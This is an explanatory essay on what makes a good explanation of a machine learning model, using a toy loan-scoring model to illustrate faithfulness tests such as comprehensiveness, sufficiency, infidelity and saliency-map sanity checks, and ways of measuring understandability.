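# What Counts as a Good Explanation of a Machine Learning Model

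## What does it mean to explain a machine learning model?

A machine learning model is a computer program that turns an input into an output using numbers learned from data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. The items in the input are called features, such as an applicant's income, a word in a text, or a pixel in a photograph. The output for a given input is called a prediction, even when it isn't about the future, as when a model labels a photograph "Siberian husky". The numbers inside the model are its parameters. Training adjusts them until the predictions fit a set of examples. After training, the parameters stay fixed and determine the output for every possible input. A large model has so many parameters that a person can have all of them and still have no idea why a photograph got its label.

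People want explanations of a model for different reasons. *Explaining Machine Learning Predictions*, a tutorial by Lakkaraju, Adebayo and Singh at the 2020 NeurIPS conference on machine learning, lists several. An engineer wants to know whether a model tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Someone checking a bail model for bias wants to know whether race or gender drives its risk scores, and a rejected borrower wants to know what to change. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, finds that such requests arise where accuracy on test data leaves out something that matters. For example, a hiring model should serve productivity, ethics and the law, but nobody knows how to write the last two as a formula to maximise.

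### A small loan model

Suppose a bank scores applicants on three features: income, debt (both in thousands) and the number of missed payments. Its model is

score = income − 2 × debt − 15 × missed payments

where the last term counts only if the debt is above 10. The bank approves a loan at a score of 20 or more. The parameters are the multipliers 1, 2 and 15, the debt threshold of 10 and the cut-off of 20. Ana has an income of 50, a debt of 12 and one missed payment, so her score is 50 − 24 − 15 = 11 and the model refuses her. The typical applicant, with an income of 60, a debt of 10 and no missed payments, scores 40.

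| Applicant | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 12 | 1 | 11 | Refuse |
| Typical applicant | 60 | 10 | 0 | 40 | Approve |
| 3 | 80 | 12 | 1 | 41 | Approve |
| 4 | 40 | 15 | 0 | 10 | Refuse |
| 5 | 50 | 8 | 2 | 34 | Approve |
| 6 | 45 | 14 | 1 | 2 | Refuse |
| 7 | 70 | 20 | 0 | 30 | Approve |
| 8 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 26 | Approve |
| 9 | 55 | 11 | 2 | 3 | Refuse |
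| 10 | 35 | 5 | 1 | 25 | Approve |

The condition on debt is the only awkward part of the model. Applicant 5 has the same income as Ana and twice as many missed payments, but gets the loan.

### The definition and its distinctions

Lakkaraju and colleagues define an explanation as an "interpretable description of the model behavior", where behaviour means which outputs the model gives for which inputs. They require an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it represents the model accurately, and understandable, meaning that its intended reader can grasp it and use it correctly. Meeting both requirements is difficult, though either is easy to meet alone. A printout of a billion parameters is faithful, for example, and "the bank looked at your finances as a whole" is easy to read. Each requirement needs its own tests.

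The tutorial then runs through what one might actually hand to a user:

- all of the model's parameters
- many example predictions
- a summary of the model as a program, a rule or a tree of yes-or-no questions
- the most important features or data points
- a description of how to flip the prediction

The list is open-ended. Lipton also counts explanations in words, which a second model can learn to write. A language model can also give an account of its own answers.

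These forms differ in how much of the model they cover. A global explanation covers the whole model, while a local one covers one prediction or the inputs near it. Lakkaraju and colleagues turn to local explanations because a global one may be too complicated, and they narrow the definition to behaviour "in a target neighborhood". For example, the statement that an applicant loses 15 points for each missed payment is true close to Ana, whose debt is 12, but false for applicant 5, whose debt is 8 and who loses no points for missed payments. Nothing in the statement shows this limit, so a reader who has only the statement will wrongly expect the model to refuse applicants 5 and 10, the two in the table who have missed payments and small debts.

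*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) describes a trade-off between how simple an explanation is, how large a domain it covers and how accurate it is there. It adds that a local explanation gives no evidence that the model as a whole deserves trust. Someone checking the grounds of a single decision can therefore use a local explanation, but someone deciding whether to put the model into use needs a global one.

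Explanations also differ in where they come from. Lipton separates transparency, which answers "how does the model work?", from post-hoc explanation, which answers "what else can the model tell me?" Transparency can apply to the whole model, its parts or its training. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time, as anyone can with the loan model. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. In the loan model, for instance, the 15 is how much a missed payment counts against the applicant. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, which is a weighted sum of features, settles on a single solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep neural networks, which pass the input through many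 layers of simple units.

A model isn't readable just because it belongs to a particular family. Lipton points out that an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a single weight can be misleading. For example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the features include signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

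A post-hoc explanation is an explanation of an existing model that was not built to be readable. Lipton notes that people explain their own decisions this way, since the process by which a person decides may be distinct from the process by which they explain the decision. Post-hoc explanation does not reduce accuracy, because it leaves the model unchanged, but it can hide the real reasons for a decision. Lipton's example is college admissions, where officials have cited "leadership" or "originality" as reasons for decisions, often to disguise racial or gender discrimination. Lakkaraju and colleagues, in a tutorial on post-hoc methods, still advise building a readable model whenever one is accurate enough for the purpose. Post-hoc methods are for the remaining cases, including those where an investigator has only a company's proprietary black box.

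Many post-hoc methods fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original. Mittelstadt and colleagues doubt that a surrogate is an explanation. They compare it to Newtonian physics, which works well for engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. A scientist who knows where the approximation fails can use it to answer many questions, but a layperson who is told that it is how things work may be misled. They call surrogates a "do it yourself kit" for explanations. On this view, the explanation is the statement that a competent user derives from the surrogate, such as "with a smaller debt the answer would have been yes".

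### Behaviour, mechanism and the question "why"

A model's behaviour differs from its mechanism, the internal computation that produces the behaviour. A researcher can study a model from outside, by collecting inputs and outputs, or from inside, by examining its parameters and activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes before its output). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies models from inside, describes the distinction in the same terms. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the internal side "functionality" and observes that one can explain how a particular output came about without knowing every relationship inside the model.

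Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The bank could replace its model with a program that never computes a score. If the debt is 10 or less, this program approves anyone whose income is at least 20 plus twice the debt. If the debt is higher, it raises the required income by 15 for every missed payment. It makes the same decision as the original model for every possible applicant.

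Real networks can also perform the same task with different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examined networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Earlier work had found one algorithm in such a network, but this study found several, and which one emerged depended on details of the architecture. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) constructs two small networks that follow identical input–output laws at the moment the answer is read. One sends signals round among four noisy units, and the other passes them along a chain. Setting the input and reading the output at that moment cannot tell the two apart, however many trials are run. Recording from one interior unit can distinguish them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

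This seems to leave the tutorial's definition open to objection. The definition requires a description of behaviour, and philosophers of science commonly distinguish description from explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which may describe a species accurately in every detail without explaining anything a biologist wants to know about it. A complete record of the bank's decisions would have the same limitation. Ana could look herself up in it and learn that the model refuses her, but not why.

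On Carl Hempel's classic account, one explains an event by deducing it from at least one law of nature together with the particular circumstances. The loan formula and Ana's three numbers do entail her refusal, and some philosophers have proposed that any neural network can be explained in the same way, with its configuration serving as the law. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, doubt that a network amounts to a law and remark that the proposal has little to do with what researchers in the field do. Deduction is also too lenient a standard, because one can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height.

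Most later accounts therefore ask for causes, but they disagree about how much of the causal story is necessary. One school requires the mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) illustrates this position with a randomised drug trial, which can establish that a drug causes recovery but leave its mechanism of action unknown. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take this view of neural networks. They argue that the reason for a prediction lies in the model's internal mechanisms, and that a black box that yields only predictions is like an oracle. They therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which an explanation has if it yields the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which it has to the extent that its intermediate steps match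 the model's activations at each layer.

The other school draws mainly on the philosopher James Woodward. For Woodward, one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second, where an intervention is an experimental change that affects the second only through the first. An explanation must then answer what he calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". A man's taking birth control pills does not explain why he doesn't get pregnant, because he wouldn't get pregnant without them either. Ana's missed payment passes this test, because setting it to zero while holding her income and debt fixed raises her score to 26, which earns her the loan. One can check this without looking inside the model. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) follows Woodward and builds causal models of algorithms' behavior from the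 outside. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) similarly hold that a person understands a model to the degree that they can predict how changing a feature will change the output.

Woodward's account weakens the guidebook objection but doesn't refute it, because some descriptions of behaviour do fail to explain. In the table, the model refuses three of the six applicants with missed payments and one of the four without, but we can't work out from that association alone what would happen to Ana without her missed payment. A description that covers altered inputs would include the answer. Models are far easier to explain in this way than birds or patients, because anyone who can run a model can change one feature, keep the rest fixed and run it again. If "description of behaviour" includes what the output would have been for other inputs, the tutorial's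 definition does describe an explanation, at least for a question like Ana's.

Other questions require knowledge of the mechanism. Investigators can observe behaviour only on inputs that someone has tried, and two models that agree on all of those may differ on the next one. Knowing a model's internal steps gives some reason to expect a particular output on an untried input. It also shows where to intervene if the model needs repair, a benefit that *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) treats as central to mechanistic explanation. The same paper calls a strict opposition between mechanism and behaviour misleading, because researchers find mechanisms partly by studying behaviour, especially errors and odd cases.

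Examining a model's internals does not guarantee a single explanation either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) looked for mechanistic explanations of networks and found that several different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that a given part could be interpreted in several ways. Williams and colleagues would not see multiple explanations as a problem in themselves, since biologists also describe mechanisms at many levels, from molecules to ecosystems, and choose the level to suit the purpose. But anyone who calls an explanation "faithful" needs to specify what it is faithful to. For example, an account of the loan model as a score with a cut-off is faithful to the behaviour of the bank's replacement program but false about its mechanism.

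### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Every explanation so far has been about the model itself. But scientists often train a model on brain scans or earthquake data to learn about brains or earthquakes, and they hope that an explanation of the model will also explain what it predicts.

Weld and Bansal describe a readable model, from work by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with a history of asthma. The hospital records showed the same pattern, probably because asthma patients had received faster and more aggressive treatment. It would be dangerously wrong to conclude that asthma itself protects people with pneumonia. Doctors who read the explanation as a fact about the model could spot the fault and correct it.

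Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a better model, more carefully explained, would not close the gap. A model *h* is reliable if its predictions match the outcomes of the phenomenon *f*, and an explanation *g* is faithful if it correctly describes *h*. Neither check takes the causal or mechanistic structure of *f* as an input, so even together they cannot show that *h* works as *f* does. Oh and Jin support this argument with three cases, each harder to catch than the one before.

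The mildest example comes from networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect a viral respiratory infection in chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images. Faithful explanations showed that they relied partly on laterality markers, the labels that distinguish a patient's left from right, because the positive and negative images came from different sources. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output much more than swapping random patches of the same size. On images from other hospitals, where the markers were no longer associated with the diagnosis, performance fell by roughly half.

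Suppose the misleading feature, such as how a patient is positioned for the X-ray, matches the diagnosis in every population that anyone can test. A model that relies on positioning and a model that relies on signs of disease would then make identical predictions on all available data, and validating them on more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one could reveal the difference, but by assumption no such patient turns up. Researchers would have to create such a case by altering an image, or find a ward that positions everyone alike, and either step requires already knowing something about the phenomenon.

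The last case has no misleading features. Two models agree with the phenomenon on every possible input, but only one has an internal structure like the phenomenon's own. Both are perfectly reliable, and each can have a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist who happens to have the first model and believes its explanation is true of the world is right, but a colleague with the second model would have exactly the same grounds for a false belief. The first scientist's belief is therefore true only by luck, so it is not knowledge.

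One reply is to build causal assumptions into the model, so that it can only have structures like those of the phenomenon. Oh and Jin grant that a faithful explanation of such a model can describe the world, but they answer that the knowledge came from the person who chose the constraint. The constraint also limits only what that person specified. It may fix which parts of the model feed into which, but leave how each part works as unconstrained as before.

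I think the argument succeeds mainly because it is modest. It concerns claims about how a phenomenon is organised and does not dispute the use of models for prediction. Oh and Jin also accept that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest hypotheses, provided that theory, experiment or comparison with better-understood systems gives those hypotheses some support. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) is more optimistic about learning from models. It too criticises current methods for conflating two goals, auditing a model and drawing conclusions about a phenomenon, but it also proposes a way to achieve the second. The two positions need not conflict, since a conclusion about which quantities are associated is weaker than one about what produces them.

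In lending, whether the difference matters depends on who is reading. Ana has to deal with the model, so she needs a faithful account of it. A credit officer might notice from the same formula that missed payments carry no penalty when debts are small, and infer that people with small debts who miss payments are safe borrowers. That inference is about people, so the officer would have to test it by looking at who repaid.

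## When is an explanation faithful, and how is that tested?

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the model, while plausibility is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two, although an explanation can easily have one without the other. Suppose a developer trains a second program to explain a model's decisions in words, using explanations written by people as examples. The program learns to write as people do, but nothing in its training ties the text to what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and believes that the model reasoned that way.

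*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) measured the two qualities separately. It is a collection of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. On its movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of scoring words by importance, including attention weights and LIME. Attention weights are numbers inside a network that control how much each word contributes to its processing. LIME fits a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of the text. The attention weights agreed better with the human marks, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280 on a scale that ends at 1. But LIME was better at finding the words the network relied on, since deleting its highest-ranked words lowered the network's confidence by 0.187 on average, against 0.129 for the attention weights.

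For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep people's opinions of an explanation out of any test of its faithfulness. They also exclude the task's correct answers, because an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. They exclude users' performance too, and illustrate why with an imagined system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would perform better with these highlights because the punctuation would warn them of errors, but none of the highlights would accurately explain the model's decisions. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats usefulness as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

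The argument against human judgement, that people who already understood the model would not need the explanation, applies to large networks but not to models built to be understood. For example, anyone can check a statement about the loan model against its formula. Some of the studies below use models or tasks with known answers to check whether tests of faithfulness work.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

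Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness, so they sorted the existing tests by the assumptions each relies on. They identified three such assumptions without endorsing any of them, and the loan model violates all three.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If so, a method that gives different explanations for two models that make identical decisions must be wrong about at least one of them. Fidelity, the share of inputs on which a stand-in model such as a small decision tree gives the same output as the original, relies on the same assumption. But the bank's replacement program makes the same decisions as the loan model without computing a score. Faithful explanations of how the two programs work must differ, and a test based on the assumption would reject them for differing, so the assumption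 is safe only for explanations of behaviour.

The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Testers who rely on it change an input slightly and check that the explanation stays much the same. But a faithful explanation sometimes has to change abruptly. An applicant with an income of 80 and one missed payment scores 60 with a debt of 10 and 43 with a debt of 11, and the bank approves the loan either way. The missed payment has no effect on the first score but lowers the second by 15 points, and a faithful explanation has to reflect that. Stability is also too easy to achieve, because an explanation that is the same for every input is perfectly stable, as Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*.

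The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Anyone who reads a heat map, which colours each word or pixel by its importance, relies on something like this assumption. In Ana's case, the contributions are not independent. Replacing her debt of 12 with the typical applicant's 10 raises her score by 19 points, and removing her missed payment raises it by 15. Doing both raises it by 19, not 34, because the penalty for missed payments disappears once the debt is down to 10.

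If the assumptions fail for a model with three features, counterexamples will be easy to find for a network with millions of parameters. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that researchers kept publishing such counterexamples, typically concluding that an explanation method was unfaithful. They consider this unproductive, because an explanation simplifies the model and must therefore depart from it somewhere. They propose measuring the degree of faithfulness instead, either for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input. For example, the statement that each missed payment subtracts 15 points holds for six of the ten applicants in the table, which a yes-or-no verdict would not show. Jacovi and Goldberg leave open how to calculate the degree, and how much faithfulness is enough will depend on how someone wants to use the explanation.

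### Tests that remove features

Many tests remove part of the input and record what happens to the output. Let *x* be the input and *R* the set of features that the explanation names as the reasons. Let *s* be a number that expresses how strongly the model supports the output in question, such as the probability that a text classifier assigns to the class it chose. DeYoung and colleagues then define two measures:

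comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone)

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence in its output drops when the features named by the explanation are removed. A high value means the output depended on those features, and a negative value means the model became more confident without them. Sufficiency measures how much confidence drops when only the named features are kept. Despite the name, a low value is better because it means those features were enough to produce the output.

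Suppose the bank tells Ana that it refused her because of her debt. An application can't have blank fields, so we replace a removed feature with the typical applicant's value. The typical applicant has an income of 60, a debt of 10 and no missed payments. We can define *s* as the bank's score with its sign reversed, so that a higher *s* means a stronger case for refusal. Ana's score is 11, so her *s* is −11.

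If we keep only Ana's debt, the score is 60 − 24 − 0 = 36 and the bank approves the loan. Debt alone was not sufficient for the refusal. If we replace only her debt, the score is 50 − 20 − 0 = 30 and the bank approves the loan again, so the refusal did depend on the debt. "Refused because of debt" passes one test and fails the other. The same calculation for each of the three features gives:

| Reason given | Score with this feature replaced | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Score with only this feature kept | Sufficiency (low is good) |
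|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21 | 10 | 30 | 19 |
| Debt | 30 | 19 | 36 | 25 |
| Missed payments | 26 | 15 | 40 | 29 |

Every score in the table is at least 20, so each reason passes the dependence test and fails the sufficiency test. Keeping any two of Ana's features also leads to approval, with scores of 21, 26 and 30, so only her complete application is sufficient for the refusal. The best single reason is debt by comprehensiveness but income by sufficiency.

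Other explanations give a number for every feature instead of naming a few. Yeh and colleagues test these with a measure called infidelity:

infidelity = average of [ *I* · *φ* − ( *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*) ) ]²

Here *φ* (phi) is the explanation, a list with one number per feature, and *I* is a change to the input, also with one number per feature. The product *I* · *φ* multiplies each feature's change by its number in the explanation and adds up the results, which gives the change in *s* that the explanation predicts. The expression in round brackets is the actual change in *s* when the input goes from *x* to *x* − *I*. The average is over input changes that the tester chooses, and an infidelity of zero means that the explanation predicted the change in *s* exactly for all of them.

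For Ana's refusal, we could take *φ* from the loan formula (−1 for income, 2 for debt and 15 for missed payments) and use the three replacements in the table as the changes, weighted equally. The explanation correctly predicts that *s* falls by 10 when Ana gets the typical income and by 15 when she loses her missed payment. For debt it predicts a fall of 2 × 2 = 4, but the real fall is 19, so the infidelity is (0 + 15² + 0) / 3 = 75. An explanation with 9.5 for debt instead of 2 would have an infidelity of zero. But if the tester lowers Ana's debt only from 12 to 11, the explanation with 2 predicts the fall exactly, while the one with 9.5 overestimates it by 7.5 points.

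Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this point. For each collection of changes, they derive the explanation with the lowest infidelity, and several well-known methods are the best for different collections. The gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature, is best for very small changes to one feature at a time. Occlusion, which scores a feature by the effect of removing it, is best for setting one feature at a time to zero. The tester's choice of changes therefore partly determines which method scores best.

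### Inputs the model never saw

Deleting half the words of a sentence, or covering part of a photograph with a grey square, produces an input unlike anything in the training data. Training adjusts a model's outputs on familiar inputs, but its outputs on very different ones are largely arbitrary. If the model's confidence falls after a deletion, the cause may be the loss of important information or just the unfamiliarity of the altered input.

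Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate this with a language model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To remove a word, a tester replaces it with a placeholder that stands for a hidden word. Every test then compares the model's output for some word with its output for the placeholder. The model cannot have learned its output for the placeholder from the data, because no training example contained it. That output depends mostly on the random numbers training started with and on the designer's settings, and so does any measure that uses it.

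The value that replaces a removed feature matters even when a model's formula holds everywhere. Suppose we set removed features in the loan example to zero instead of their typical values. Keeping only Ana's debt then gives 0 − 24 − 0 = −24, which means refusal, so debt now passes the sufficiency test. It passes for a bad reason, because the model also refuses an application with zeros throughout, which scores 0.

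One response is to retrain. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) remove the features that the explanation ranks as most important and train a new network on the remaining data. Because the new network has been trained on data with these gaps, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. The procedure takes a lot of computation, since they train five times for each explanation method and each amount of removal. They also note that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. A feature that the original network relied on heavily can therefore look unimportant, because the new network can use a substitute. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that the procedure is also persistently biased in favour of blurry importance maps.

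Hase and colleagues object to the reasoning behind retraining. They say that a particular trained model's confidence undoubtedly fell because its input features were replaced. Asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model. Their own objection to tests on unfamiliar inputs is that the results mislead readers, who expect a list of important features to reflect what the model learned from its data, not the random starting point of its training.

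Their remedy is to add copies of the training examples with most of the words removed to the model's training data. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets, but the test results changed a great deal. On one dataset, the comprehensiveness of explanations found by random search dropped by 24 points. On another, which consists of pairs of sentences, the order of two methods reversed. In ordinary models, LIME had a worse sufficiency score (20.0, where lower is better) than Anchors (11.9), a method that looks for a few words that almost always lead to the same prediction. In the specially trained models, LIME scored better than Anchors, at 27.1 against 31.0.

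These figures do not isolate the effect of unfamiliar inputs, because the extra training also changed the models that the methods had to explain. For the same reason, the remedy helps a developer who plans to test explanations from the start, but not an auditor who receives a finished model and has to test it as it is, including its arbitrary reactions to gaps. It seems best for the auditor to repeat the test with several replacement values and to distrust any result that appears with only one of them.

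### Randomising the model

Another way to test an explanation is to change the model while keeping the input the same. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which tested maps that highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing learned remained. In a separate experiment, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact. After each change, they produced a new map for the same image and measured how closely it resembled the original map. If a map is the same for a trained network and a random one, it cannot depend on anything the network learned.

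Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed, however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues destroyed. Guided Backprop is a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the layers, which makes the pictures cleaner. Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by GradCAM's coarser one. The plain gradient and GradCAM on its own passed. The failed maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which is standard image software that marks sharp transitions without using a trained model. An observer who sees the outline of a bird and knows that the label is "bird" may conclude that the map explains the label.

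Visual inspection was unreliable for other methods too. With integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, the bird was still visible after several steps of randomisation. But the signs of the pixel scores, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the label, almost immediately lost all relation to the original signs.

Adebayo and colleagues also randomised the data by shuffling the labels of the training images, then trained networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

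Passing the check proves little, because random explanations can pass it. A bank that told every refused applicant their income was too low would fail, since its letters would be the same whatever the model's parameters were, but a bank that picked the reason for each letter at random would pass. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves something similar for images. Maps of random noise do very well on the check because two unrelated patches of noise do not resemble each other. The gradients of deep networks are also noisy, so their good results may partly reflect the noise.

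Failing the randomisation check is also weaker evidence against a map than it first appears. Binder and colleagues covered regions of images with blurred patches and compared the effect on the output with the importance the maps gave those regions. By this measure, Guided Backprop did substantially better than the gradient methods that beat it in the randomisation check. They argue that parts of a faithful map should stay the same when only the upper layers of a network are randomised. If the lower layers don't pass on information about a patch of grass, the upper layers can't use it, so randomising them should leave the grass unimportant. This is a good argument about partly randomised networks, but it doesn't explain why Guided Backprop's maps also stayed the same when no trained layers were left.

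*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) offers an explanation for that case. The digit is the only object in a picture of a handwritten digit, so a map might reasonably highlight it whether the network is trained or random. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the maps for trained and random networks should differ. One task joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for an untrained one, so the method does depend on the model, at least on this task. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should use an explanation that ignores the model, but they conclude that the check may be too weak for choosing between methods, since the plain gradient and Guided Backprop both passed their version of it.

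### When tests disagree

Guided Backprop fails one test and does well in another, and debt is the best reason for Ana's refusal by one measure but not by another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that tests can disagree in this way without any of them being mistaken. They consider only tests that alter the input and keep the model fixed, which excludes retraining and randomisation. Three choices define such a test. The comparisons are the altered inputs that the tester compares with the original. The assessment rule determines which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation rule combines the results into a single figure.

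| Test | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the named features | A larger fall in *s* is better | None needed, as there is one comparison |
| Sufficiency | The input with only the named features | A smaller fall in *s* is better | None needed, as there is one comparison |
| Infidelity | A collection of changed inputs | A smaller squared error in the predicted change is better | Mean |

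Shanklin and colleagues describe eight published tests in these terms. Most aggregate the results by taking the mean, though one uses the correlation between the predicted and actual changes. This choice can matter as much as the others. The explanation of Ana's refusal taken from the loan formula was exactly right about two replacements and wrong by 15 points about the third, so its mean squared error was 75. An explanation that was wrong by 9 points every time would have a worse mean squared error, 81, but a tester who cared about the largest error would prefer it.

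Each test can rank a different explanation best. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four yes-or-no features and three explanations of the same output, each of which ranks best on a different test in the table. Changing a feature from no to yes never lowers this model's score, so the example does not rely on odd behaviour by the model.

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for such conflicts. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they might be measuring the same quantity with different amounts of error, or they might share a requirement that is incomplete. Shanklin and colleagues favour the third. Everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model, but accuracy requires a definite claim, and many explanations do not contain one. "Refused because of debt" can mean that the refusal depended on the debt or that the debt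 was enough for it. For Ana, the first statement is true and the second is false. Comprehensiveness gives the correct answer about the first, and sufficiency gives the correct answer about the second.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) concluded that current tests of faithfulness are not reliable enough for real use. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, they trained decision trees on images. Because a decision tree is transparent, they could obtain explanations that they knew to be perfect and check whether the tests scored them as perfect. None did, and the best test was 30% away from the value it should have given.

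The loan model suggests a partial reply. The numbers −1, 2 and 15 come directly from its formula, and they state exactly how Ana's score changes with one more unit of income or debt, or one more missed payment. But they poorly predict what happens when her debt drops to 10, and their infidelity was 75. When a perfect explanation does badly on a test, the test may be checking a different claim from the one people had in mind when they called the explanation perfect. This defence works only if its proponent can state the claim the test does check and show that the explanation is inaccurate about it.

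Some faithfulness tests seem to disagree with others because they are noisy, rather than because they test different claims. *DocXEval* (2026) compared explanation methods for models that read documents as both text and images. Several faithfulness tests ranked the methods in moderately similar ways, but two showed no correlation with any other test. A test of an unusual claim might well produce an unusual ranking, but these two also failed to separate the methods reliably, which noise would explain much better.

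The evidence on explanations in words is harder to interpret. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness tests to explanations from four language models. On a dataset of commonsense questions, the tests gave opposite results in 48% of cases on average, with a range of 36% to 54% across models. Two coin flips would also disagree about half the time, so this rate is compatible with tests that give random results. It is equally compatible with two accurate tests of unrelated claims, and the rate alone cannot show which is true.

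I think Shanklin and colleagues are right that we must decide what a test should be accurate about before we can say whether it is accurate. However, their framework does not show that any existing test is reliable, and they acknowledge that measurement error can exist alongside the differences they describe. A company could also abuse the framework by running several tests and then finding a reason to prefer the one its explanations passed. Shanklin and colleagues require the setting to justify the choice of test, and they use the reasons American lenders must give refused applicants as an example. Choosing the test before seeing the results would be a further protection.

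Once the claim is fixed, a tester can try the test on a case with a known answer, as Yona and Greenfeld did with the espresso and the baboon. If the test gives the wrong answer, it is a bad test of that claim. Stating the comparison in the explanation also helps. Anyone who can run the model can check the claim "With the typical applicant's debt and nothing else changed, you would have got the loan," whereas readers of "Refused because of debt" have to guess what the bank means.

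## When is an explanation understandable, and how is that tested?

An accurate explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. A credit officer can use the loan formula to work out any decision in a few seconds. An applicant who isn't used to formulas may learn nothing from it, even though it is just as faithful to the model. Understandability therefore depends on both the explanation and the reader.

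Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that how understandable an explanation is probably depends on the user's time and expertise, among other things. Someone making a decision at a patient's bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may spend days on one. Expertise affects how people group information into units, which the paper calls cognitive chunks. For example, a clinician may group autism and ADHD as developmental conditions, while a layperson sees two unrelated words. Experts may also prefer a larger, more sophisticated model to a small one if the larger model confirms facts they know.

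Researchers have measured understandability in several ways, and each can mislead.

| Measure | What the tester records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Lines, rules or features in the explanation | A short explanation may rely on ideas the reader lacks |
| Number of concepts | New terms the reader has to learn | A term that is new to one reader is familiar to another |
| Reading time | Seconds until the reader answers a question | A fast reader may have skimmed |
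| Ratings | How clear or helpful readers find the explanation | Readers may feel that they understand when they don't |
| Simulatability | How well readers predict the model's outputs | Readers may predict well without using the explanation |

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests by how closely they resemble real use. In an *application-grounded* evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, to test explanations meant for doctors, researchers would have doctors use them to make diagnoses and compare the results with those of doctors given explanations written by people. In a *human-grounded* evaluation, people do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one, so researchers can recruit members of the public. A *functionally-grounded* evaluation uses a formal measure, such as the depth of a decision tree, instead of human participants.

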